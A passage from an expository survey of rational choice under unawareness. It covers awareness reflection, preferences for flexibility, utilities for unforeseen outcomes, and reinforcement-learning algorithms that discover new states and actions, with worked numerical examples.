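The principle does not apply if something besides greater awareness will affect the agent's judgment. Steele and Stefánsson call this epistemic interference, and their examples include mind-altering drugs and an arts festival that changes someone's whole way of thinking without making it better or worse. The agent has no reason to defer to her later self in such cases, but they are hard to recognise. Since Steele and Stefánsson hold that almost any revision can be rational, she cannot identify interference by how far her beliefs move, and has to look at what would cause the change.

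The principle also requires her to have well-defined predictions. If she has no probability for R, the bookmaker cannot set his prices. She may have no idea what she will later think about sun, and someone who doesn't suspect a gap makes no predictions about filling it. Steele and Stefánsson therefore offer a weaker version that applies only when there are two definite figures to compare.

When the woman who saw the local bathers packing up heard of mist, her probability that they had a good reason rose from 0.35 to 0.75. Before hearing of it, she also had to allow for the chance of finding nothing. If a search would settle whether she had missed anything, she should expect to end at 0.75 with a probability of 0.2 and at 0.25 with a probability of 0.8. These average out at the 0.35 she started with, so she should not expect a rise on average, even though the rise may seem predictable.

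### Bound by an average

Awareness Reflection limits what the woman expects without giving her a rule for revising her beliefs. In Steele and Stefánsson's weather example, she gives sun and cloud a probability of 0.4 each and "??" 0.2. She thinks the discovery will favour either sun or cloud, with equal probability.

| | Now | If it favours sun | If it favours cloud | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
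| Sunny | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Clouded | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| ?? | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

She satisfies Awareness Reflection, because the averages match her present beliefs. But she is certain to break reverse Bayesianism, because sun and cloud are equally probable now, and after the discovery one will be three times as probable as the other.

Anyone who plans to follow reverse Bayesianism also satisfies Awareness Reflection. When she anticipates a discovery, she expects it to split her placeholder, so she plans to keep all her present probabilities, including the one for "??". Her expected probabilities are then the same as her present ones. Awareness Reflection is therefore the weaker requirement, and the Dutch book supports only this one. A bookmaker cannot exploit the woman in the table, because he cannot predict which way her beliefs will move any better than she can.

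The requirement can still force her to change either her current probabilities or her plan for revising them. Suppose she notices that, like the students in Warwick, she tends to give a possibility more probability once she can name it, and she expects her probability for "??" to rise from 0.2 to 0.3. If she thinks the later figure will be better, she should raise "??" to 0.3 today and take a total of 0.1 from sun and cloud. If she thinks the increase will come from a bias, it counts as interference, and she can keep 0.2 now and plan to resist the increase later. Awareness Reflection does not determine which of these is true, and it would also allow 0.02 if she expected her later probability to average 0.02.

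## Choosing when something unforeseen may happen

The woman used her diary to value a day at the beach at 6 + v/11, where v is the value of a beach day in weather she has not thought of, but she cannot learn v from the diary. Economists have mostly studied v by asking what a person's choices would show about her attitude to things she cannot imagine. Their theories are still useful to her, because they must specify how v affects her choices before anyone can infer v from those choices.

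### Keeping options open

The economist David Kreps suggested looking at how much flexibility people want. Dekel and colleagues quote his reasoning that someone who knows unforeseen things may happen will not want to fix all her later actions today, even if she can make them depend on everything she does foresee.

Kreps's formal theory concerns menus, which are sets of options from which a person will choose later. Suppose the woman must decide tonight which of three activities to keep open for tomorrow, and that she always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, a person who chooses among menus behaves as if she had a list of possible situations in mind and expected to learn which one she was in before making her final choice. The value of a menu m is then

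V(m) = Σₕ max U(b, h),

where U(b, h) is the value of option b in situation h, and the maximum is over the options on the menu. An observer can build the list from her choices without asking what she has in mind. If adding cycling to a menu makes no difference to her, for example, her list contains no situation in which cycling would beat everything already on the menu.

Unfortunately, different lists can fit the same choices. Dekel and colleagues give an example with two lists of three situations each.

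| | List 1: h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | List 2: h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reading | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three activities are worth 1, 2 and 3 on the first list, and 3, 5 and 6 on the second. Longer menus are worth more than shorter ones on both lists, and also on a list of all six situations, so an observer cannot take a longer list as a sign that she worries more about the unforeseen. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved this problem by allowing menus to contain lotteries, such as a 30% chance of swimming and a 70% chance of reading. If she values lotteries by their expected utility in each situation, her choices among these richer menus fit only one list.

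Even a unique list does not explain why she wants flexibility. She may have thought of every kind of weather and every activity but not know what she will feel like doing in the morning. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, proves that any preferences that meet Kreps's conditions could belong to someone who is fully aware but unsure of her future tastes.

There is still good reason to expect people who suspect a gap in their awareness to want flexibility. Li points out that someone who expects her awareness to grow would rather act on tomorrow's preferences than today's. In standard theories of changing preferences, by contrast, people want to bind themselves in advance. But a wish for flexibility does not prove awareness of unawareness. Dekel and colleagues wrote in 1998 that the field still lacked a counterpart to Ellsberg's urns, a simple choice that the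 standard theory clearly could not explain.

### Refusing to commit to any plan

Piermont gives the example of Hal, who will need a new smartphone in six months. His mother, Avril, will buy it for him. If Hal is unsure only about prices and specifications, he can leave her a contingent plan, with instructions such as "buy phone x if it costs less than phone y, and otherwise buy phone y". A sufficiently detailed plan will get him the phone he would have chosen himself, so he gains nothing by waiting to choose. But if he suspects that there may be a phone he has never heard of, no plan of his can guarantee this, because he cannot name that phone.

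In Piermont's model, a plan is acceptable to Hal if he knows that, when the time comes, he will not know of an available option he prefers to the one the plan prescribes. Piermont proves two results for models with finitely many states. Someone who is aware of every option in every state always has an acceptable plan, and someone who finds every plan unacceptable must know that there may be something she is unaware of. She can be wrong to suspect this, as in one of Piermont's examples, where the agent already knows every option that exists but refuses every plan because she thinks there may be others.

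An experimenter could test for this without mentioning any unfamiliar phone. Hal writes down the best plan he can think of and the smallest payment he would accept to be bound by it. The experimenter then draws a payment at random. If it is at least as large as Hal's figure, he receives it and must follow the plan. Otherwise, he chooses for himself later. Hal has no reason to misstate his figure, because it affects only whether he is bound, not the size of the payment drawn. If he were fully aware, he would ask for nothing, so a positive figure means he suspects a gap in his awareness. The experimenter can learn this without knowing what is missing.

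The test depends on what a plan may contain. A plan in Piermont's model has to name the option, so Hal cannot write "the fastest phone under £500, whatever it is". If he could, he would have less reason to wait. Piermont also acknowledges that people may refuse to commit for a reason unrelated to unawareness, namely that they doubt a court could verify a contract's conditions.

A person who suspects a gap in her awareness may also demand more before agreeing to a contract once she learns part of what she was missing. In another of Piermont's examples, Avril wants to hire Hal to write a program. The best language depends on which of two equally likely states occurs. Hal knows C++ and Java, but in the second state both of them would be better off if he used Haskell, which he has never heard of. At first he thinks that working on his own app would be worth 3 to him in the first state and 4 in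 the second. If Avril mentions Haskell, he realises how much he may be missing and raises these figures to 6 and 5. He accepts a contract only if it gives him at least as much as he expects from the app in each state.

| Contract | Hal, first state | Hal, second state | Avril, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ or Java, with 1 extra for Hal in the second state | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C++ or Haskell, with nothing extra | 3 | 5 | 4 |
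| C++ or Haskell, with 3 extra for Hal in the first state | 6 | 5 | 2.5 |

The second contract is better than the first for Avril, and at least as good for Hal in both states. But Hal will reject it once she proposes it, and the third contract, which he would accept, is worse for her than the first. She therefore does better not to mention Haskell. Better still for her is a contract that specifies C++ for the first state and leaves the second open. If the second state occurs, she can then propose Haskell, which gives Hal exactly the 5 he demands. Piermont concedes that an incomplete contract might itself make Hal suspicious.

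### A utility for "none of the above"

Piermont's test shows whether someone suspects a gap, and the payment Hal asks for indicates how much the gap matters to him. The payment does not separate how likely he thinks a discovery is from how good he expects it to be. Karni and Vierø separate the two in a theory that gives a utility to a consequence nobody can yet describe.

In their example, a patient must choose between two medicines. She knows of two outcomes, success and failure, and adds a third, "none of the above", for any unforeseen long-term effect. A state assigns an outcome to each medicine, so there are nine states. She can fully describe only the four in which each medicine either succeeds or fails.

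Karni and Vierø want to infer her attitudes from bets that someone could settle. A bookmaker can promise her whatever new consequence turns up, if one does, but would have nothing to deliver in a state where nothing new turns up. The theory therefore allows "none of the above" as a prize only in the states where at least one medicine has an unforeseen effect. If her choices among such bets satisfy conditions much like those of ordinary expected utility theory, they reveal a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, including the one she cannot describe.

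Suppose success is worth 1 to her, failure 0 and an unforeseen effect v, and that she has these probabilities:

| | Success | Failure | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| New medicine | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The old medicine is worth 0.7 and the new one 0.8 + 0.1v, so she should take the new one if v is above −1. To find v, an observer can ask about prizes she would receive only if something unforeseen happened. Suppose that, in those states, she is indifferent between a certain failure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of success and a 1/4 chance of the unforeseen effect. Then 0 = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × v, so v is −3. The new medicine is worth only 0.5 to her, so she should stay with the old one. Another patient might find the unknown exciting and have a v above 1, meaning they would prefer an unforeseen effect to a cure.

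Karni and Vierø also describe choices that would show an observer that she has a third outcome in mind. If she had to bet on which medicine would succeed, she would bet on the new one, yet she takes the old one. If she considered only success and failure, both choices would depend on the same chances, and she would choose the same medicine each time.

But the observer has to know what is on her list. If she has heard that the new medicine can cause headaches, her choices may only show that she dislikes headaches. Piermont makes the related criticism that theories of this kind require the modeller to know in advance which outcomes the person is aware of.

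Karni and Vierø contrast their theory with an earlier one by Grant and Quiggin, which has two unforeseen consequences, one better than anything known and one worse. In that theory, an option open to bad surprises ranks below every option free of surprises, so the patient would have to reject the new medicine however unlikely an unforeseen effect was. Karni and Vierø's theory gives "none of the above" a probability and a utility, so she can accept a small risk of something unforeseen when the known benefits are large enough.

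A person's estimate of the chance of further surprises can change after a discovery. When explorers mapped a new region of the Earth, fewer regions remained unmapped. When biologists discovered the structure of DNA, they answered some questions but found how much more there was to learn. Karni and Vierø therefore let the probability of "none of the above" fall, rise or stay the same. They measure the change by whether the person becomes less or more willing to bet on another surprise.

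### Many periods of possible surprises

A patient who takes a medicine for years has many chances to be surprised. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to such cases. The number of possible histories grows quickly. With two medicines and one known outcome, there are four possibilities for the first period, because each medicine may have the known outcome or a new one. If one new outcome turns up, there are two known outcomes and a placeholder for another new one, which makes nine possibilities for the next period. After three periods there are 618 possible histories, compared with 64 if every period had four possibilities.

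Vierø keeps this manageable mainly by assuming that the patient now values all unknown outcomes alike, no matter when she would discover them, and that her attitude to the unknown never changes. She then maximises a discounted sum of expected utilities, in which every outcome she cannot yet describe has the same fixed utility. When she discovers one, she gives it its own utility and may change her plans, though she will still think her old plan was right given what she was aware of when she made it.

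In an application to finance, investors hold an asset whose future dividends may take values they have never considered. Vierø finds that the asset's price and their expectations of it fluctuate more than they would if the investors' awareness did not grow.

Vierø describes the second assumption as perhaps the most controversial in the theory. It prevents a bad discovery from making the patient more pessimistic about later ones. Vierø defends it by arguing that the patient knows nothing about the values of undiscovered outcomes, so she can reasonably keep the same outlook after any discovery. But if the first five unforeseen effects were all harmful, that would seem to be evidence about the sixth, and a patient who started with no information would have particular reason to learn from it.

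### The chance of a surprise and its value

Some actions are more likely than others to turn up something new, and an agent may choose an action partly for that reason. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, build this into a model of someone who learns about cause and effect by acting. She has beliefs about several causal models, each of which specifies what affects what. In the basic version, she acts as if one of those models must be right, even if she has already had to abandon others. In the version for an agent who suspects a gap, each action a also has a subjective chance of a surprise, ξ(a), which she updates as she observes results. By a surprise, Halpern and colleagues mean an observation that none of her models can explain. The value of a surprise is v\*, her best guess at how well she will do from then on. The value of an action is

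Val\*(a) = ξ(a) × v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected payoff now + δ × expected value of continuing),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future.

Suppose first that the agent has no future to consider. A familiar action has a 0.02 chance of a surprise and otherwise gives a reward of 5, while an unfamiliar action has a 0.3 chance of a surprise and otherwise gives a reward of 4. The familiar action is worth 0.02v\* + 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 + 0.02v\*, and the unfamiliar action is worth 0.3v\* + 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 + 0.3v\*.

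| Value of a surprise, v\* | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.90 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.30 |
| 7.5 | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 5.80 |

The unfamiliar action is better once v\* exceeds 7.5. A surprise must be worth more than the familiar payoff of 5 because she gives up some of her ordinary payoff for a better chance of it. If the two actions had ordinary payoffs of 2 and 1 instead, the threshold would fall to 4.5, and if they had payoffs of 10 and 9, it would rise to 12.5. Halpern and colleagues likewise conclude from the formula that she is drawn to novelty only when the options she understands offer little.

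A longer future makes novelty more attractive, because a discovery that improves every later period can make up for many small sacrifices. Suppose δ is 0.9 and her estimates stay the same until a surprise occurs. A payoff of 5 in every period is then worth 50 in total, and the unfamiliar action becomes better when v\* exceeds about 53. A surprise therefore needs to be worth only about 6% more than a lifetime of the familiar payoff, whereas with no future it had to be worth 50% more than a single payoff. In practice, the chance of a surprise will probably fall as she gets used to the unfamiliar action, and she may then go back to the familiar one.

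The model also covers people who never discover their mistake. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe who pray before dawn every day because they believe the sun will not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so they never see anything that contradicts this belief. They value a morning with the prayer at 9 and one without it at 0. If they thought skipping the prayer had a 0.1 chance of surprising them, and praying had none, skipping it for a single morning would be worthwhile only if v\* was above 90. Suspecting that they have misunderstood the world therefore gives them a reason to experiment, but that reason may not outweigh what they think they would lose.

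The possibility of a surprise can also be a reason for caution. A colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the result to be worth −1 to him, which is better than the −2 he expects if he does nothing. But people start breeding cobras to collect the bounty, many of the snakes escape, and the result is worth −5. If he had assumed a 0.3 chance that the bounty would lead to a surprise, and valued a surprise at −5, he would have valued the bounty at 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−5) = −2.2. Since that is worse than −2, he would have done nothing, even if he had never imagined that people might breed cobras.

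### Caution about cooling the planet

Steele and Stefánsson apply the same reasoning to the policy-maker who might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, a technique called solar radiation management. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, but nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change. Steele and Stefánsson give no figures, but these would fit the case:

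| | Works as planned (0.6) | Severe smog (0.2) | ?? (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 10 | 2 | v |
| Do not spray | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Spraying is better in both of the outcomes she can describe. If she considered only those, its expected utility would be (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 2)/0.8 = 8. With the third column included, its expected utility is 6.4 + 0.2v, so she should not spray if v is below −32.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that a cautious person needs no further rule for avoiding unknown dangers, because expected utility theory already allows this kind of caution. The policy-maker can turn down an option that looks good in every outcome she can describe if she thinks the outcomes she cannot describe are likely enough and bad enough. The theory does not require her to be cautious, though. If she puts v at −30, she should spray.

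An observer who sees her refuse can infer something about v, but not much without knowing how likely she thinks "??" is. Her v must be below −32 if she gives "??" a probability of 0.2, but below −392 if she gives it only 0.02 and keeps the other two probabilities in the same ratio. The bets in Karni and Vierø's theory would distinguish these cases. Steele and Stefánsson note that the inference fails entirely if she thinks some factor she has missed could split every outcome on her list. She then has no fully described outcomes to compare with the rest.

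The zero in the bottom right of the table is also an assumption, since warming may cause unforeseen disasters too. If not spraying is worth −20 when something unforeseen happens, she should reject spraying only if v is below −52. Steele and Stefánsson's table allows for this because each option has its own value under "??". Karni and Vierø give all unforeseen consequences the same utility, and Halpern and colleagues likewise use one v\* for all actions. In those models, actions can differ in how likely they are to lead to a surprise but not in how bad the surprise is likely to be. This may be acceptable for two similar medicines, but it is a serious limitation when one option could alter the planet's climate.

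A cautious policy-maker also has reason to find out more before deciding. Steele and Stefánsson cite Quiggin's proof that, within his framework, gaining awareness is worth more to a more risk-averse agent.

### Where could a value for the unknown come from?

All these calculations require a value for the unforeseen, but the theories do not explain where an agent should get it. The philosopher Laurie Paul doubts that people can evaluate experiences unlike any they have had. As Steele and Stefánsson describe this view, a person can rely at most on how much she values discovery itself. They similarly interpret Karni and Vierø's v as a measure of how much a person likes being surprised.

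A liking for surprise may be a good enough guide for the film festival, since surprise is part of what people go for. It is a poor guide for a policy-maker deciding whether to spray particles into the stratosphere, because her enjoyment of surprises has no bearing on how much damage an unforeseen side effect would do. Steele and Stefánsson argue that she should judge "??" from evidence, as she would any other vaguely described event. For example, she may give it a negative value because the unforeseen effects of earlier large technologies were mostly harmful disruptions of natural and social systems.

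This seems right, but the evidence depends on which past cases she counts. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and it wiped out the cactus as they had hoped. Other species introduced to Australia to control pests had much worse results. When scientists first sent information between computers in the late 1960s, few people foresaw that billions would carry computers in their pockets, and many would count this as a good surprise. A policy-maker who compares spraying with other large interventions in nature may reach a negative v, while one who compares it with new technologies in general may not. Like the woman's diary, the record may also lack the rare disasters that matter most.

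Learning from such a record also conflicts with Vierø's assumption that attitudes to the unknown never change. Halpern and colleagues include a rule for updating the chance of a surprise, but none for updating v\*. An agent who followed Steele and Stefánsson's advice would need to update both.

The woman at the beach may not need an exact estimate of v. She only has to ask whether she has any reason to expect something worse than her threshold of −11, which is an easier question. This helps when the threshold is far from anything plausible. The policy-maker's threshold of −32 is harder to dismiss, because it seems plausible that a global intervention could have a side effect several times as bad as success would be good.

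### Does exposure to the unforeseen change how people take risks?

There are few experiments on this, and they concern the assumption of invariant risk preferences, which Karni and Vierø also used to derive reverse Bayesianism. Under this assumption, someone who prefers a guaranteed 40 to an even chance of 100 or nothing will still prefer it after discovering that an unrelated choice had an outcome she had never considered.

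Karni and Vierø describe two experiments from 2016 with different results. Ma and Schipper tested the assumption directly and could not reject it. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov found that people's risk preferences did change after they had been in an environment where they did not know all the possible states.

Ma and Schipper suggest a way to reconcile the two experiments. Participants in the other experiment may have kept suspecting that they had not been told everything. If so, their attitudes to known risks may have stayed the same while their attitude to the unknown changed.

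Aversion to risk is hard to distinguish from suspicion of an unannounced outcome. Suppose a participant values money in proportion to its amount and must choose between a certain 4.6 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. The gamble is worth 5, so she should take it. But if her earlier experience makes her suspect a 0.1 chance of some unannounced outcome, which she values at zero, the gamble is worth only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to her. She takes the certain amount, and an experimenter who assumes that she believes the stated odds will conclude that she has become more averse to risk.

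## Algorithms that learn while their list of states and actions grows

The woman at the beach decides every morning, unlike the policy-maker who might cool the planet, who decides only once. She can therefore learn as she goes and spend time looking for possibilities she has not thought of. Computer scientists have designed learning agents for this situation. Some set aside effort in advance to look for what is missing, while others adjust only when something unforeseen turns up. We can tell them apart by asking whether an agent would behave differently if it knew that its list of states and actions was complete.

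The usual model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the woman now sees the weather before she decides. Her states are "sunny" and "clouded", and her actions are "beach" and "home". A policy specifies an action for each state, and her best policy is to go to the beach when it is sunny and stay at home otherwise. A learning algorithm starts without knowing the probabilities or rewards. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not following the best policy from the start.

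Standard algorithms for this problem need the full list of actions, and most also need the full list of states.

### An action for finding other actions

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, consider missing states the easier problem. An agent that arrives in a new state can try its usual actions there. But it can't take an action it is unaware of, however many states it visits. So they give the agent one extra action, called explore, which doesn't change the state but may make the agent aware of another action. For example, the woman might spend a morning asking around and hear of a path to a sheltered cove.

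A discovery function, D(j, t), gives the probability that exploring succeeds on try t, if j actions remain undiscovered and the first t − 1 tries have failed. How it changes with t depends on the search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it as she rules out places. A mathematician looking for a proof may become less hopeful with each failure. If each try tests a random item from a fixed collection, the probability stays the same.

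Suppose exactly one action is missing. The probability of failing t times in a row is

[1 − D(1, 1)] × [1 − D(1, 2)] × … × [1 − D(1, t)].

Since 1 − x is never greater than e⁻ˣ, this product is at most e raised to the power −[D(1, 1) + … + D(1, t)]. If the sum in brackets grows without limit, the probability of missing the action falls to zero. If the sum stays finite and no single try is certain to succeed, that probability never falls below some positive number. Halpern and colleagues prove that this sum determines whether an agent can learn to behave almost as well as the best policy, and that its rate of growth determines how long learning takes.

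| Chance of success on try t | On the 10th try | Tries for a 90% chance of discovery | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 every time | 0.100 | 22 | 44 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0.091 | 9 | 99 |
| 1 − ln(t + 1)/ln(t + 2) | 0.035 | 1,022 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.008 | impossible | impossible |

In the first two rows, the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries. This is the condition for learning in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and the accuracy required. In the third row the sum still grows without limit, but so slowly that the agent would need impractically many tries. In the last row, which is Halpern and colleagues' example, the chance that the first t tries all fail is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which never falls below one half. If the best action the woman knows is worth 6 a day and the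 cove is worth 12, no method can give her an expected average above 9, even if she knows that exactly one action is missing and how good it is.

An algorithm called URMAX learns whenever learning is possible. It extends the earlier algorithm RMAX, which treats anything it has not tried often enough as if it brought the highest possible reward. The best plan on that assumption either earns nearly as much as possible or leads the agent to try something unfamiliar. After enough tries, RMAX replaces the assumption with what it has observed. URMAX treats exploring in a similar way, with a quota for each state. If there are N states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure, the agent stops exploring a state when D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … reaches ln(4N/δ). For ten states and a δ of 0.05, that takes 67 tries if the chance of success is always 0.1, and about 1,200 if the chance on try t is 1/(t + 1).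 The agent doesn't need to know how many states and actions there are, because it starts with low guesses and keeps raising them.

URMAX therefore represents the possibility of a missing action before finding one. It would stop exploring if its list of actions were known to be complete. Otherwise it explores until it has met its quota, without weighing what a discovery would be worth. The later agent of Halpern, Piermont and Vierø does weigh this, by assigning a value to a surprise.

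The main difficulty is that the agent needs the discovery function from the start. A designer can supply one when the search covers a finite, well-understood collection, such as combinations of a helicopter's controls. The woman has no such collection, and no amount of experience would let her work out the function. Two functions can agree for the first thousand tries, or any larger number, and then differ, with one sum growing for ever and the other levelling off.

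The algorithm also depends on the assumption that discovery is never less likely when more actions are missing. Halpern and colleagues give an example where this fails, in which the chance of success on try t is 1/(t + j), where j is the number of missing actions. The probability that the first t tries all fail is then j/(t + j), so a hundred failures in a row have a probability of about 0.01 if one action is missing, but 0.9 if 900 are. Finding nothing would be poor evidence that little is left to find, and an agent with no upper limit on the number of missing actions could do arbitrarily badly.

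Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, apply the model to a humanoid robot that learns to walk. An action is a sequence of joint positions. Ten basic positions and up to five time steps already give 111,110 sequences, most of which make the robot fall over. Rong and colleagues call an action useful if it changes the robot's state without destroying the robot or leaving it out of control. They count the robot as unaware of a useful action until someone has programmed that action or the robot has simulated it. The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards, but only some of its gaits were efficient, and only some resembled human walking. The robot is unaware only in the broad sense that Steele and Stefánsson use, because it can generate every sequence but does not know which ones are worth trying.

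### Learning about fungus from a neighbour

The explore action does not specify where new ideas come from. In Innes, Lascarides and colleagues' *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), they come mainly from an expert. In the paper's example, an agent that grows barley has learned over several harvests which grain and fertiliser to use. One year, many of the crops are deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus has infected them, that it spreads in high temperatures, and that fungicide prevents it. The agent now has a new variable and a new action, neither of which it would probably have found by planting more barley.

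The agent keeps its beliefs in a decision network, a diagram whose nodes stand for actions, features of the world and the reward. An arrow from "fertiliser" to "yield" makes "fertiliser" a parent of "yield", and means the probabilities for yield depend on how much fertiliser the agent uses. The agent can revise any part of the network, including the list of nodes.

The agent can detect a gap in its list of states and actions in three ways. First, two harvests may look the same in every way it knows about but bring different rewards. Since the reward is a fixed function of the state, some variable must be missing. Second, the expert's advice may seem to conflict. For example, the expert may say after one harvest that pesticide would have been better, and after another that it would have been worse, though both years look the same to the agent. The agent infers that the years differed in some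 way it can't describe, and asks what the difference was. The expert might answer that the temperature was high. Third, the expert may recommend an action the agent has never heard of. The expert introduces at most one new term at a time, so the agent doesn't have to fit several new variables into its network at once.

When the advice conflicts, the agent knows that there is a variable it is unaware of, but it cannot name that variable. Halpern and Rêgo's quantified logic expresses this kind of knowledge. Before the conflict, the agent has no such knowledge and behaves exactly as it would if it knew that its list was complete.

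### What the farmer keeps and what it throws away

When the agent learns of a new variable Z, it has to decide which of its old variables might depend on Z. For each set of parents it had considered for an old variable, it keeps a share 1 − ρ of that set's probability and moves the remaining share ρ to the same set with Z added. Innes and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 in their standard agent. If that agent had been 80% sure that yield depends only on fertiliser and 20% sure that it depends on fertiliser and soil, it would now give those two sets 72% and 18%, with 8% on fertiliser and Z, and 2% on fertiliser, soil and Z.

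| Parents of yield | Before | After learning of fungus |
|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Fertiliser and soil | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Fertiliser and fungus | not considered | 0.08 |
| Fertiliser, soil and fungus | not considered | 0.02 |

The first two possibilities keep their ratio of 4 to 1, as they would under reverse Bayesianism, though here the probabilities are of causal structures rather than states. The same objection applies. Hearing of a fungus that thrives in damp soil might well make a farmer think soil matters more than she had supposed, but this agent changes the ratio only when it gets further evidence.

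The agent's old records are a harder problem because they do not include whether there was fungus in earlier years. Estimating the missing entries would take a lot of computation, so the agent discards the records and keeps the probabilities it learned from them. It gives these probabilities the weight of a small number of imaginary observations, 20 in total in the experiments.

Suppose the agent has recorded 1,000 harvests. It used fertiliser in 500 of them, and 70% of those gave a good yield. After learning of fungus, it replaces the 500 fertilised harvests with ten imaginary ones, seven of them good. If four of the next ten fertilised harvests are good, its estimate falls from 0.70 to (7 + 4)/20 = 0.55. If it had kept its full records, its estimate would have fallen only to 0.69. The faster change helps if fungus has made the old average misleading, but the agent has also discarded good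 evidence about any relationships that fungus doesn't affect.

Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and therefore about two million states. The agent began with two of the variables and learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence. The table gives the average reward per decision that each version was still losing at the end. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50. The two columns show the problems on which the standard agent did best and worst.

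| Version of the agent | Best problem | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never revises its list | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Revises its list but discards what it had learned | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Revises its list and keeps what it had learned (standard) | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Has all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Revising the list and keeping earlier conclusions each clearly improved the final policy, but the gain in total reward over the whole run was much smaller. On the problem it learned best, the standard agent's total reward was only 0.7% higher than that of the agent that never revised its list. Help from an expert who stepped in after almost every mistake cut the total by 30%, partly because each message used up a turn.

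The agent that knew all the variables from the start ended with the best policy, but it took over two and a half hours to run, while the standard agent took 21 minutes. It was slower because it had to consider very many possible arrows before it had the evidence to rule any out. Starting with a short list and extending it can save work for an agent with limited computing power, provided someone supplies the missing items.

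That proviso matters because the expert in these experiments knows the whole problem, never makes a mistake and always cooperates. As soon as she names a variable, the agent can observe it. The first way of detecting a gap also works only if rewards don't vary randomly, because otherwise two identical harvests could bring different rewards by chance.

### Coffee, widgets and toy trucks

In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), Innes and Lascarides extend the method to problems in which one action affects what the agent can do next. They prove that, if every variable matters to the best policy, the agent's average loss eventually falls to the level the expert tolerates. In one test, a robot has to fetch coffee and should take an umbrella when it rains. At first it knows only how to move and whether its owner has coffee. With a strict expert, it learns the best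 policy. With a tolerant expert, it never learns about the umbrella, because getting wet matters too little for the expert to correct it. An agent using this method can therefore remain unaware of something forever, but only if that thing makes little difference by the expert's standards.

A larger test, in which the agent shapes, paints and connects widgets, had 774,144 combinations of state and action. The agent again reached the best policy, and reached it faster when it kept what it had learned before each discovery.

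In 2019 the agent and the expert communicated in a formal language, but later work in this line moved towards ordinary speech and physical tasks. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (2023) considers a user who teaches a robot a new way of acting after deployment, for instance to wipe up an unfamiliar substance.

*Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes an agent that starts with no concepts of the parts or structures it will encounter. It builds toy trucks in a simulation with 22 types of part and six types of truck, while a teacher shows it what to do and corrects it. A correction by itself is ambiguous. If the teacher stops the agent from fitting a yellow part to a dump truck, the rule might be that coloured parts must not be yellow, or that one particular part must be red,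 and either rule might apply to all trucks or only to some. Over 30 series of 40 tasks, the agent learned from fewer examples when the teacher stated general rules, such as "dump trucks have a dumper", than when she only named parts or corrected single choices.

The result suggests that language helps an unaware learner because one sentence can supply both a new concept and a rule for using it. But the simulation gives the agent the exact position and outline of every object, and the teacher follows a fixed protocol. The agent also relies on the teacher for each new concept, so it could not discover dumpers without one.

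### Treating the unknown as average

An agent without a teacher must still act when it reaches a state it didn't know existed. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, propose giving the new state the average value of the states the agent already knows. Their agent has a fixed list of actions but only a partial list of states. It learns over T episodes of H steps each, and always begins in a familiar state.

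In the beach example, an episode can be a single morning. The woman has learned the value of each action in sun and in cloud, and then she wakes up to mist.

| | Beach | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 10 | 5 |
| Clouded | 2 | 5 |
| Misty, first estimate | 6 | 5 |
| Misty, true value | 0 | 5 |

On the first misty morning she goes to the beach, because its estimated value is 6 and the alternative's is 5. She finds out that the beach is worth 0 in mist, so she will choose better on later misty mornings. Averaging gives her starting estimates, which ordinary learning then corrects.

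The agent has no belief about new states before it meets one. It chooses among the actions it knows by their estimated value, and finds new states as a by-product. It would do the same if it knew that its list was complete, so it handles new states without representing the possibility that they exist. Halpern and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that RMAX could already handle states it had not known about, although Zhu and colleagues describe this situation as unstudied in research on learning from rewards.

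Zhu and colleagues' main result is a limit on regret. With high probability, it grows no faster than

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

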